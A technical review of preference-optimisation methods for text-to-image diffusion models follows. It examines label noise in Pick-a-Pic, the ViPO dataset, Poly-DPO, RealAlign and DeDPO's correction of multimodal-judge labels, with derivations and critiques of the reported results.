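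Soft labels need several votes per pair, and most large datasets have only one. In HPD v2, ten people ranked each group of test images, but only one person ranked each group used for training. Five votes cost five times as much as one and still give only a rough estimate. If 60% of people prefer one image, the standard error of a five-vote estimate is about 22 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues used the designers' vote shares as soft labels to train their small model, giving more weight to pairs with stronger agreement. SmPO-Diffusion, a 2025 variant of Diffusion-DPO, instead uses a reward model to estimate how divided people would be. This is much cheaper, but the estimate may have the same errors as the reward model's other predictions.

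An average is also misleading if people belong to camps with opposite tastes. If half of all users want vivid colours and half want muted ones, a soft label of 0.5 matches neither group's taste. Zhu and colleagues argue that their designers had no such camps, because the majority's choices rarely formed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles appeared for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. But this test can't rule out two camps. In a panel of five, one camp would have at least three members, so the majority's choices would follow that camp's order and form no cycles. Better evidence is that in each group, one designer disagreed with the others most, which looks more like a single outlier than a divided panel.

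Another approach is to create pairs on which people would rarely disagree. In *Seeing Through Preferences*, Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026) started with 7,459 human-labelled pairs and made copies of each winning image, altering its sharpness, structure or appearance but keeping its content. They labelled the original as the winner and the copies as losers. They used ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer to help discard copies too similar to the original and select a varied set from the rest. No person or judge has to compare the images in the new pairs, but the labels assume that every alteration made the image worse. The new pairs teach the model to avoid the flaws that the alterations introduce, but add no information about which of two good images people would choose.

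## ViPO and RealAlign: improving the image pairs

An accurate label is of limited use if the two images are a poor pair. Two works from 2026 address the images as well as the labeller. For ViPO, Li, Wu and colleagues built a million new pairs from recent generators and had multimodal judges label most of them. RealAlign uses photographs as winners and damaged copies as losers, so nobody has to compare the images to label them.

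### Conflicting labels in Pick-a-Pic

To show what is wrong with older pairs, Li and colleagues scored Pick-a-Pic v2 with PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP and an aesthetic scorer. They report that all five favoured the same image in only 20.79% of pairs. If each scorer had chosen at random, all five would have agreed in 6.25% of pairs.

ViPO's 20.79% very likely counts the pairs in which all five scorers agree with the human label, not just with each other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, ran the same five scorers on the same dataset and found 176,999 such pairs out of 851,293, which is also 20.79%. Two different counts would hardly match to four digits, and the two teams share members. On this reading, the rate expected by chance is 3.125%, since all five scorers match the label in only one of 32 possible outcomes.

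Either way, the other 79% of labels aren't necessarily wrong. Each scorer's ratings often differ from people's choices, so all five will rarely match a label, even a good one. A conflict can also reflect a sensible choice. For example, someone who asked for a dragon may knowingly pick the plainer of two images because only that one has a dragon in it.

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that in the first version of Pick-a-Pic, nearly half of the winning images had a lower aesthetic score than the losing image, about 40% had a lower CLIP score, and over 70% scored lower on at least one of the two. The last figure is roughly what one would expect if looks and prompt-following were unrelated in these pairs.

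Diffusion-DPO trains on labels that don't record which quality decided them. If one winning image is prettier but less faithful to its prompt than the loser, and the next is more faithful but less pretty, the two updates partly cancel. Liu, Li and colleagues prove that such labels produce conflicting gradients. But if users care about both qualities, only the conflicting pairs show how much of one they would give up for the other, so filtering out those pairs loses that information.

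The choice of filter then becomes a choice of taste. The 2025 study trained a scorer on Pick-a-Pic pairs that had passed different filters and used it to pick winners and losers while training SD1.5. Each filter required the winner to score at least as high as the loser on CLIP and VQAScore, but they differed on aesthetics:

| Filter on the aesthetic score | Pairs kept | Aesthetic score | GenEval | PickScore |
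|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering at all | All | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| Winner at least as high | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
| Winner up to 0.5 lower | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| Winner up to 1 lower | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

Compared with no filtering, the strict filter made images prettier but no better at following prompts, while the loosest filter improved prompt following but not appearance. The human labels were the same throughout. *VisionReward* (2024) filters even more strictly, keeping a pair only if one image dominates the other across many separately scored qualities.

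Liu, Li and colleagues keep the conflicting pairs but replace their labels. Their method, Semi-DPO, first trains a diffusion model on the 176,999 agreed pairs. For the remaining pairs, nearly four fifths of the data, it ignores the Pick-a-Pic users' choices and uses the trained model's denoising errors to pick the winners. Training then continues on the high-confidence picks. After two rounds, SD1.5 reached 47.3 on GenEval, compared with 43.0 for Diffusion-DPO. For SDXL the lead was only 0.4 points, and Semi-DPO did worse than Diffusion-DPO on T2I-CompBench's tests of colour, shape and texture.

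### Poly-DPO

Li and colleagues keep both the pairs and the human labels, and change the loss instead. Let p = σ(logit) be the probability that the model in training gives to the labelled winner. The Diffusion-DPO loss is −log p, which equals an infinite sum:

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Poly-DPO changes the coefficient of the first term from 1 to 1 + α and leaves the others alone, which gives

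L = −log p + α(1 − p)

When the logit rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). The −log p term therefore has a gradient of size 1 − p, and the added term has one of size αp(1 − p). Together they make

(1 − p)(1 + αp)

so Poly-DPO multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1 + αp. The table gives the size of the gradient for three values of α, where α = 0 is ordinary Diffusion-DPO:

| p | α = 0 | α = 8 | α = −1 |
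|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.18 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.003 |

In the earlier worked example, where p was 0.82, a reversed label had about four and a half times the influence of the correct one. With α = 8, the ratio falls to about one and a half (2.00 against 1.36). The most influential pairs are now those for which the model's prediction is least certain, rather than those whose labels contradict its training so far. That should help on Pick-a-Pic, where many labels contradict one another. Li and colleagues tried ten values from −1 to 10, and α = 8 worked best on that dataset.

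Poly-DPO raised SD1.5's GenEval score to 49.9 and SDXL's to 60.3, compared with 43.0 and 58.0 for Diffusion-DPO. SD1.5's PickScore was 21.48 with Poly-DPO and 20.95 with Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-KTO, which also limits the damage from wrong labels, came close to Poly-DPO on HPSv2.1 (28.06 against 28.30) but reached only 43.7 on GenEval.

Resistance to bad labels may not explain the whole gain. At p = 0.5, where training begins, α = 8 makes the gradient five times as large. This may not matter much, because many optimisers rescale gradients, but Li and colleagues don't report a run of ordinary Diffusion-DPO with a higher learning rate. They also compared values of α on prompts from the test sets they later used for the scorer results, which may inflate those results slightly. None of these prompts came from GenEval.

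A negative α is meant for pairs that are too easy. The researchers created such pairs by matching each winner with a loser made for a different prompt. Under ordinary DPO, the model soon became confident about these pairs and learned to reproduce the winners but not the subtler differences. With α = −1, a pair's influence fades much faster as p rises.

On the new ViPO pairs, any α between −1 and 1 gave about the same result, so the team set it to 0 and trained with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. ViPO takes this as confirmation that the data are good and suggests using the best α to diagnose other datasets. However, the comparison with Pick-a-Pic is confounded because the ViPO runs started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. An α near 0 also can't show that labels are correct, because a judge that always makes the same mistake still produces consistent labels.

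The similarly named *α-DPO* has the same aim, but its α means something different. It replaces the divergence that DPO implicitly minimises with one that its developers expect to be less sensitive to mislabelled pairs.

### A million new pairs

ViPO's images measure 1,024 pixels, a higher resolution than Pick-a-Pic's, and each pair has its own prompt. There are five categories of 200,000 pairs. "Several multimodal judges" is only a partial description of the labelling, because the procedure differs by category:

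| Category | Images in each pair | How the winner is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-following | Two from Seedream 3.0, one of them made from an altered caption | The image from the original caption wins |
| Text in images | Two from Seedream 3.0, Qwen-Image, HiDream-I1 or FLUX.1-dev | A text-recognition program, then Seed-VL-1.5 if both images pass or both fail |
| People | One from Seedream 3.0, one from an existing collection or another generator | Seed-VL-1.5 |
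| Composition | One from Seedream 3.0, one from Qwen-Image, HiDream or Midjourney 7 | Majority of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Seed-VL-1.5 and Q-Insight |
| Aesthetics | One from Seedream 3.0, one from DALL·E 3 | Majority of the same three |

Only 400,000 of the million labels therefore come from a vote among judges. In the prompt-following category, no judge compares the images. Qwen2.5-VL-32B writes a detailed caption for an existing picture, and Seed-VL-1.5 changes one detail in the caption, or occasionally two or three, such as the season, a pose or the number of objects. Seedream then generates an image from each caption. As with DDSPO's deleted words, the label relies on the assumption that the generator followed each caption. But changing one detail leaves the two images much more alike than deleting words does, so it is clearer what is wrong with the losing image.

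Seedream 3.0 supplies one image in every pair in three categories, 600,000 pairs in all. If its images are usually preferred, a model can reduce its loss by copying Seedream's general look, much as models trained on Pick-a-Pic can copy Dreamlike's. Li and colleagues don't report how often Seedream's images were preferred. In the people category it must have been often, because the other images came from a pool that included 44,501 DALL·E 3 pictures chosen for their anatomical flaws. ByteDance, which employs some of the researchers, makes both Seedream and Seed-VL-1.5, so Seed-VL-1.5 might favour Seedream's images when judging pairs, though nobody has tested this for ViPO.

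The team cannot release Seedream's images for licensing reasons, so the public version uses images from FLUX.2-dev instead. It also uses three newer judges, Qwen3-VL-30B, Molmo2-8B and Seed-1.8, which vote on every pair.

### The check against 18 annotators

To test the judge labels, Li and colleagues had 18 people compare 40 image pairs from each category. The judge agreed with the majority vote on 84.0% of the pairs, compared with 74.9% for individual annotators. On the dataset's video pairs, the judge did slightly worse than individuals (71.7% against 72.2%).

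With 200 image pairs, the standard error on the 84% figure is about 2.6 points. The figures for single categories are much less certain. The judge matched the majority on 38 of 40 aesthetics pairs (95%) and 37 of 40 prompt-following pairs (92.5%). That leaves 93 matches out of 120 (77.5%) for text, people and composition together.

The human figure is more doubtful than the judge's. For images and videos combined, the paper gives 74.7% as the average annotator's agreement with the majority, but elsewhere it gives a mean of 87.2% for what appears to be the same quantity. The judge's combined score of 81.2% is higher than the first figure but lower than the second. Differences in how many pairs each person judged can't explain the gap, because the 18 annotators gave 4,378 answers on 260 pairs, so nearly all of them must have judged nearly every pair.

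Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the labels with human choices on a large scale, and that the dataset may contain the judges' biases.

### Fine-tuning or preference training

The team trained each image model in two stages, with supervised fine-tuning on the winners followed by Diffusion-DPO on the pairs. Reporting only the final scores would credit the preference labels with gains that came from the fine-tuning. The stages look like this for four models, where text accuracy is the share of requested words that the model draws correctly:

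| Model and test | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| SDXL, GenEval | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| SD3.5-Medium, GenEval | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| SD3.5-Medium, DPG-Bench | 84.24 | 84.24 | 87.71 |
| SD3.5-Medium, text accuracy | 43.8% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DPG-Bench | 83.84 | 83.59 | 87.31 |
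| FLUX.1-dev, text accuracy | 48.8% | 21.3% | 68.6% |

For SD3.5-Medium, fine-tuning accounts for 11 of the 14 points gained on GenEval. On DPG-Bench, most of the 3.47 points added by preference training made up for a drop during fine-tuning. The model reached 86.84 after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and fell to 84.24 by step 4,000, but the team used the later checkpoint because text and human figures were still improving. Measured from that checkpoint, preference training appears to account for the whole DPG-Bench gain, but the final score is only 0.87 points above the best fine-tuned checkpoint.

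The result is clearer on the public version of the dataset, where fine-tuning alone took SD3.5-Medium to 87.57 on DPG-Bench and preference training added another 2.28 points. The losing images therefore do seem to help, though less than the main table suggests.

An experiment on SD1.5 shows that the fine-tuning stage depends little on labels. Fine-tuning on the winners raised PickScore from 20.89 to 21.92. Fine-tuning on both winners and losers, which needs no preference labels, raised it to 21.74. Fine-tuning on the winners and then applying Diffusion-DPO raised it to 22.19. About two thirds of the total gain thus came from training an old model on pictures by much better generators, without using preference labels.

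The preference labels made without a judge were surprisingly effective. When the team ran the DPO stage for SD3.5-Medium on one category at a time, the prompt-following pairs gave 88.55 on DPG-Bench, higher than training on all five categories together. They also improved text accuracy more than the pairs made for that purpose (66.8% against 63.4%). In these tests, changing the caption produced labels at least as good as a judge's, though each figure appears to come from a single run.

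People checked only the labels, so all the evidence that the trained image models improved comes from automatic evaluation. Some of that evidence is weak. GPT-4o's score for human anatomy in SD3.5-Medium's images rose from 73.25% to 85.25%, but GPT-4o performed close to chance when Parthasarathy and colleagues tested it on impossible poses.

### RealAlign: photographs as winners

Better generators reduce the flaws in a pair, but the label still records only which image is better. If one hand has six fingers and the other has seven, an annotator can correctly prefer the first, and the model learns to move towards six. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, point to winning images in Pick-a-Pic that have visible defects and unnatural colours. They argue that a preference between two flawed images doesn't show what a good one would look like. Their method,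 RealAlign, uses a professional photograph as the preferred image.

Ordinary DPO has trouble with such pairs because photographs differ greatly from the images the model generates. RealAlign therefore begins with Diffusion-DRO, the method in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*. Diffusion-DRO learns a reward that ranks a set of good images, on average, above the model's own. Like DPO, it writes the reward as a log ratio between the trained and reference models. The network that defines this reward is also the best generator for it, so only one network needs training. A copy of that network, updated at intervals, generates the images for comparison.

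For any image, let g be the amount by which the trained model's denoising error is lower than the reference model's. The loss is

L = max( m, g_own − g_photo )

where g_photo is for a noisy photograph and g_own is for a noisy image the model made itself. Nobody added noise to the model's own image, so its target is the noise that the second copy predicted. Lowering this loss makes the network better at denoising photographs, as in supervised fine-tuning, and moves it away from its own earlier predictions. The threshold m, which RealAlign sets to −0.001, stops this from going on indefinitely. If the error on the photograph has fallen by 0.0008 and the error on the model's own image has risen by 0.0003, the difference is −0.0011. That is below the threshold, so the pair has no further effect.

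Diffusion-DRO tested its method on SD1.5, using the 500 Pick-a-Pic images that HPSv2 scored highest. People preferred the resulting model's images to those from plain SD1.5 75% of the time, and to those from a model fine-tuned on the same 500 images and then trained with Diffusion-DPO 57% of the time.

RealAlign's second stage applies ordinary Diffusion-DPO to new image pairs. A program finds the main subject of each photograph, and an inpainting version of SD1.5 redraws that area from the caption. The redrawn subject usually looks worse, so the photograph is labelled the winner and the edited copy the loser. Because the background is identical, the update concentrates on the subject. Bansal and colleagues also made losers by damaging winners, but they started from generated images.

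Chen and colleagues trained on 512 such pairs and compared the results with those of Diffusion-DPO trained on 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs. DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality.

| Model | Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| SD1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| SD1.5 | RealAlign | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
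| SD3.5-Medium | None | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| SD3.5-Medium | Diffusion-DPO | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| SD3.5-Medium | RealAlign | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

RealAlign matched or beat Diffusion-DPO on all four measures. Its lead on HPSv3 is the weakest evidence, because HPSv3 was trained on HPDv3, the dataset that the photographs come from. Both stages contributed. On SD1.5, the Diffusion-DRO stage alone raised PickScore to 20.87 and barely changed DeQA (3.75). The inpainted pairs alone raised PickScore to only 20.74 and DeQA to 3.93.

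The method of making the losing images matters little. Stronger inpainting models gave similar scores, and so did entirely new images that SD1.5 generated from the photograph's caption. Using more than 512 pairs added little benefit.

In a user study, 18 people compared images for 60 prompts. The 30 prompts for anime and concept art are the most informative, because they test whether photographs help with more than realistic pictures. RealAlign won a majority of votes on 22 of these against the original SD3.5-Medium, and on 19 against Diffusion-DPO. If RealAlign had no advantage, it would win 22 or more about one time in a hundred and 19 or more about one time in ten, so its lead over Diffusion-DPO is uncertain.

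### The taste in the photographs

RealAlign needs no annotators or judges, but human preference still enters through the choice of photographs. HPDv3's photographs come from photography websites, and its developers had already filtered them for aesthetic appeal. Chen and colleagues began with 25,096 of them and kept the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness. This filter is meant to remove flat, low-contrast pictures, but it also excludes black-and-white portraits and probably foggy landscapes, even though many photographers choose muted colours deliberately.

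The team did the remaining filtering with PickScore. They dropped every pair in which the photograph did not score clearly above the inpainted copy, which left 4,041 pairs, and then kept the 512 photographs with the highest scores. PickScore was trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, so their preferences again influence the training data. PickScore is also one of the measures in the results.

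Selecting photographs by PickScore affected the results more than the colour filter did. Without any curation, SD1.5 reached a PickScore of 20.88 and an ImageReward of 0.22. Choosing the top 512 photographs by PickScore raised these to 21.05 and 0.32. Adding the colour filter gave 21.02 and 0.35, and dropping the pairs with little visible damage gave 21.04 and 0.38. None of the team's measures tracks saturation, so these scores can't show whether the filter made the model's pictures more colourful.

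The study's own figures also cast doubt on the importance of using real photographs. Chen and colleagues ran the same two stages with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a website where users share and react to such images. On SD1.5, these gave higher scores than the photographs on all six automatic measures, including 21.57 against 21.04 on PickScore and 0.74 against 0.38 on ImageReward. Scorers trained largely on generated images may score that look higher, and no human votes compare the two versions. But if the result holds, RealAlign works mainly because its winners are pictures that many people liked, and the reactions of Civitai's users serve as free human labels.

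## DeDPO: correcting judge labels with a few human ones

RealAlign needs no judge because its pairs already have labels. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), short for debiased DPO, uses a multimodal judge to label every pair and people to label a random quarter of the same pairs. The loss uses the differences between the two sets of labels to correct the judge's labels on the rest. This is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled dataset with a much larger one that has no trusted labels. The earlier comparison between training on 1,250 winners alone and training on 1,250 pairs comes from the same project.

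### Random and one-sided errors

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 83 of 100 pairs. If its 17 mistakes fall at random, each wrong label roughly cancels a right one, leaving a net 66 correct labels. The training signal loses about a third of its strength but keeps its direction.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 pairs set a photographic-looking image against a painterly one, and that people always pick the photographic one. If the judge's mistakes were random, about 17 of its 20 labels would still favour the photographic image. But a judge could also pick the painterly image in 17 of these pairs and agree with people on everything else. Its agreement rate would again be 83%, yet only 3 of the 20 labels would favour the photographic image. If the model learned these label shares exactly, its logit for the photographic image would be about 1.6 with random errors and −1.7 with one-sided ones. The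 second model would have learned the opposite of what people want, and labelling more pairs with the same judge would not correct this.

The theory for random errors is well developed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied language models trained on labels that are flipped at a rate ε. In their analysis, flips multiply the bound on the trained model's error by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is about 1.5 when ε is 0.17. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so about 2.3 times as many pairs would make up for the flips. They also give a corrected loss:

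L = [ (1 − ε) ℓ(given label) − ε ℓ(reversed label) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Here ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss. On average, L equals the loss on the true labels, provided every label has the same chance of being wrong. Using L with the one-sided judge above would make the results slightly worse by pushing the model further towards painterly images. The formula changes the share of labels favouring the photographic image from 0.15 to (0.15 − 0.17) / 0.66, or −0.03.

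*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* shows that asymmetric noise can sometimes be treated as symmetric, which makes it easier to handle. For example, shuffling the two images turns position bias into random error, but it doesn't remove errors that depend on what the images show.

Qwen2.5-VL, the judge in the DeDPO experiments, makes errors of that kind on Pick-a-Pic. Pham and colleagues examined the prompts where it disagreed with the human labels and found that it favoured images in the requested artistic style but often failed to connect terms such as "8k" or "hyper-detailed" with realistic texture. People favoured realistic-looking images, even ones that left out details or ignored a request for a painting. The paper shows only four example prompts, so it's unclear how many of the disagreements follow this pattern.

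DeDPO also treats the human label as correct by definition, though the human may be the one in error. If someone asks for a painting and then picks the image that looks like a photograph, the method will "correct" the judge for choosing the image that matches the prompt.

### How the judge's error cancels

Let ℓ(label) be the Diffusion-DPO loss on a pair with a given label. The DeDPO loss is

L = average over all pairs of ℓ(judge label) + average over human-labelled pairs of [ ℓ(human label) − ℓ(judge label) ]

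The first average trains on the judge's labels for all the pairs, including those that people also labelled. The second measures how much the loss changes when a human label replaces the judge's. Rearranging the terms shows why the judge's error drops out:

L = average over human-labelled pairs of ℓ(human label) + [ average over all pairs of ℓ(judge label) − average over human-labelled pairs of ℓ(judge label) ]

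If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs, the two averages in the bracket estimate the same quantity, so their difference is zero on average. The expected loss is then the ordinary loss on human labels, however bad the judge is. A good judge makes the estimate less noisy. If its labels always matched the human ones, the correction would be zero and the model would train on the full dataset with correct labels.

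The formula comes from statistical work on missing data. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used it for image classification and for detecting objects in driving scenes, and explained it with the task of estimating an average. Suppose people prefer the photographic image in 70% of pairs and the judge prefers it in 40%. Mixing 1,250 human labels with 3,750 judge labels gives 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 40% = 47.5%, which wrongly makes the photographic image the minority preference. Adding more judge labels moves the figure closer to 40%. The corrected estimate adds the 30-point gap between people and the judge, measured on the human-labelled pairs, to the judge's 40%, which gives 70%.

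The correction depends on random sampling. If developers asked people only about the easy pairs, the judge would look more accurate than it is, and the correction would be too small. Pham and colleagues recommend choosing pairs for human labelling uniformly from the pool. They also tried weighting pairs differently, which can compensate for an uneven sample, but found little benefit.

A small sample also limits which errors the correction can detect. If the judge disagrees with people on 17% of 1,250 pairs, the method has only about 210 examples of the judge's mistakes to learn from. A fault that affects one pair in a hundred would appear only about 12 times. DeDPO is therefore better suited to correcting broad biases, such as a general preference for one style, than rare or highly specific errors, which Pham and colleagues list among its limitations.

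### Targets above 1

The Diffusion-DPO loss is linear in the label, so the three terms for a human-labelled pair combine into one loss with an unusual target. Let j be the judge's score for the first image and h the human label, which is 1 if the person chose that image and 0 otherwise. With N pairs in total and n human-labelled ones, the target is

w = j + (N/n)(h − j)

For a pair with only a judge label, the target is j. With 1,250 human-labelled pairs and 3,750 others, N/n is 4. If the judge scores the first image 0.2 and a person marks it 1, the target is 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4. If the person marks it 0, the target is −0.6.

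Neither 3.4 nor −0.6 is a valid probability, but the average target is. Among many similar pairs that the judge scores 0.2, suppose people choose the first image 70% of the time. The human-labelled quarter then has an average target of 0.7 × 3.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.2, and the other three quarters have a target of 0.2. The average over all the pairs is 0.25 × 2.2 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.7, which matches the rate at which people choose the first image.

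In practice, DeDPO fills half of each training batch with human-labelled pairs. The weight then falls from 4 to 2, and the target for the same pair falls from 3.4 to 1.8. The correction has the same total influence because the human-labelled pairs appear twice as often. Balancing the batches matters more as the share of judge labels grows. With 98,750 judge labels and 1,250 human labels, the weight would otherwise be 80 and the target 64.2.

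A target above 1 has an awkward consequence. With z for the logit, the loss on one pair is

ℓ = log(1 + e^z) − wz

For an ordinary label, w is 1 and the loss approaches zero as z grows. If w is larger than 1, the loss keeps falling without limit:

| Logit z | Target 1 | Target 1.8 | Target 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | −1.47 | −4.67 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −3.99 | −11.99 |
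| 10 | 0.00 | −8.00 | −24.00 |

The gradient is σ(z) − w. For a target w of 3.4, its size never drops below 2.4, so training keeps pushing the pair's logit up, however high it already is. Negative targets keep pushing the logit down. If the network must treat similar pairs alike, the other pairs counteract this and bring the logit back towards a sensible average. But a network with hundreds of millions of parameters could learn to recognise individual human-labelled pairs and make their logits ever more extreme.

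In the appendix, Pham and colleagues deal with this by assuming that all logits stay between −M and M. This makes the proof work, but it doesn't stop a real network's logits from growing. The guarantee is also weak unless M is small, because the error bound contains a factor of 1/λ², where λ = σ(M)(1 − σ(M)). For M = 2 the factor is about 91, and for M = 5 it is about 22,600. In the experiments, short training runs probably kept the logits from growing too large. SD1.5 trained for 1,000 steps and SDXL for only 100, both at very low learning rates.

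The same proof limits the bias that remains after correction to the product of the judge's error and the error in the assumed chance that a pair received a human label. Developers who draw the sample themselves know that chance exactly, so the second error is zero and so is the product. The proof requires that the judge was not trained on the human labels used to correct it.

### Results with a quarter of the human labels

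The main experiment used 5,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. Pham and colleagues kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL label the rest. They trained SD1.5 and SDXL with several methods and measured PickScore on the 1,632 PartiPrompts. "Naive mixing" is ordinary Diffusion-DPO on both kinds of labels, with no correction.

| Training | Human labels | Judge labels used alone | SD1.5 | SDXL |
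|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, human labels only | 1,250 | 0 | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| Naive mixing | 1,250 | 3,750 | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| DeDPO | 1,250 | 3,750 | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all human labels | 5,000 | 0 | 21.88 | 22.84 |

On SDXL, naive mixing barely improved on training on the 1,250 human labels alone, while DeDPO did about as well as training on four times as many. On SD1.5, naive mixing made results slightly worse. By PickScore's formula, the 0.22 gap between DeDPO and naive mixing on SDXL means about 55 people in 100 would prefer the DeDPO image.

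Across repeated tests with 15 random seeds, DeDPO's PickScore had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 on both models, so luck in generating the test images can't explain the gains. But the seeds appear to cover only image generation, so a second training run or a different random choice of the 1,250 pairs could change the scores by more.

Pham and colleagues also counted how often each method's image got the highest ImageReward score for a prompt. On this measure, DeDPO closed 91% of the gap between naive mixing and full human labelling for SDXL, but only 39% for SD1.5. The claim that DeDPO matches full human labelling therefore depends partly on which scorer is used.

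Gemini 2.5 Flash compared SDXL images for 200 prompts, with the two images in random order. It chose DeDPO over naive mixing in 76% to 78% of comparisons for general preference and visual appeal. Against the model trained entirely on human labels, DeDPO won about 57% and lost 27% to 31%, with the rest tied. Those two models had equal PickScore results, so Gemini's preference for DeDPO may reflect biases it shares with Qwen2.5-VL. Shared biases explain DeDPO's advantage over naive mixing less well, because naive mixing used the same Qwen labels.

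The evidence on prompt-following is weaker. Gemini's judgements showed little difference between DeDPO and full human labelling, and the result for prompt-following was not statistically significant in a blind comparison with human raters. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on automatic scores and call for more direct testing with people.

### Better and worse labellers

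The team replaced Qwen2.5-VL with CLIP to test how much the choice of judge matters. CLIP agreed with people on about half of the pairs, which is no better than guessing. They also tried using the model being trained to label the pairs.

| Source of the 3,750 labels | SD1.5, naive | SD1.5, DeDPO | SDXL, naive | SDXL, DeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.71 | 21.91 | 22.61 | 22.83 |
| CLIP | 21.46 | 21.90 | 22.50 | 22.57 |
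| The model itself | 21.79 | 21.84 | 22.60 | 22.62 |

If the extra labels carry no information, DeDPO should do about as well as training on the human labels alone. On SDXL, as expected, both scored 22.57. But on SD1.5, DeDPO with CLIP's labels reached 21.90, well above the 21.76 from human labels alone and almost equal to the result with Qwen's. Useful information in CLIP's labels can hardly be the main reason for that gain. Another possible reason is that targets far outside the range from 0 to 1 produce larger updates, which might help in a short run at a low learning rate. Training on the human labels alone at a higher learning rate would test this.

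Another test compared one-sided errors with random ones. The team had found that Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people about 80% of the time, so they flipped 20% of human labels at random. Naive mixing scored 21.49 with the flipped labels and 21.71 with Qwen's, so random errors did more harm than Qwen's one-sided ones at about the same error rate. This is probably because Qwen's mistakes fall mostly on close pairs, where the wrong image is nearly as good, while random flips also reverse the labels on pairs with a clear winner. One-sided errors are dangerous when they concentrate on one quality, as in the example of photographic and painterly images, but an agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they do.

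DeDPO scored 21.72 with the flipped labels. It beat label smoothing (21.62), which treats every label as slightly uncertain, and a method that trains against the worst plausible label errors (21.66). But it scored slightly below training on only the 1,250 human labels (21.76).

The gains also shrink when the judge is good. On 5,000 pairs from HPD v2, Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people 93% of the time, and DeDPO raised SDXL's PickScore only from 22.52 to 22.55. On SD1.5, an early version of the paper reported DeDPO behind naive mixing (21.66 against 21.69) and a later version reported it slightly ahead, so the difference is probably too small to matter. Pham and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the better labels. There was also little room for improvement, since training SDXL on all 5,000 human labels gave only 22.53, against 22.48 for a quarter of them.

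A further experiment held the dataset fixed and varied the labeller's agreement with people from about 50% to 90%. DeDPO outperformed naive mixing at every level, and by the widest margin with the most biased labellers. This supports the explanation based on label quality.

### Adding poorer pairs

The 5,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs were the ones PickScore had ranked highest, so enlarging the set meant adding less clear-cut pairs. With the human labels fixed at 1,250, SD1.5's PickScore changed as follows:

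| Judge labels | Naive mixing | DeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3,750 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| 8,750 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| 38,750 | 21.70 | 21.96 |
| 98,750 | 21.69 | 21.89 |

Naive mixing peaked early and then declined. DeDPO held up better, but its score also fell at the largest size, and its HPSv2 score fell from 27.80 to 27.70 over the whole range. If the 1,250 human-labelled pairs all came from the top of the ranking, they were no longer a random sample of the enlarged set. The correction would then estimate the judge's errors from clear pairs and apply that estimate to doubtful ones.

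Extra human labels didn't help either. When people labelled a quarter of each set, DeDPO scored 21.91 with 5,000 pairs and 21.87 with 100,000, which included 25,000 human labels. When people labelled half of the 5,000 pairs and the judge labelled the rest, it scored 21.85.

DeDPO came close to its best score in these experiments with only 5,000 pairs, which limits how much money it saves. The 3,750 human labels it replaced there would cost $15 at Rapidata's current price of $4 per 1,000 responses, or about $190 at five cents each. DeDPO would save much more if the labels had to come from scarce experts, or if each pair needed many votes.

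### The check without PickScore's filter

PickScore both selected the training pairs and graded the trained models. Pham and colleagues point out that every method trained on the same selected pairs, so the selection alone can't explain why DeDPO beat naive mixing, though it could have widened the gap. They therefore repeated the experiment with 5,000 pairs drawn at random from Pick-a-Pic v2, on SD1.5 and on PixArt-Σ, which uses a different kind of network.

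| Training | SD1.5, PickScore | SD1.5, best ImageReward | PixArt-Σ, PickScore | PixArt-Σ, best ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels | 21.67 | 19.1% | 22.34 | 19.0% |
| Naive mixing | 21.69 | 23.1% | 22.57 | 22.2% |
| DeDPO | 21.75 | 28.7% | 22.58 | 28.7% |
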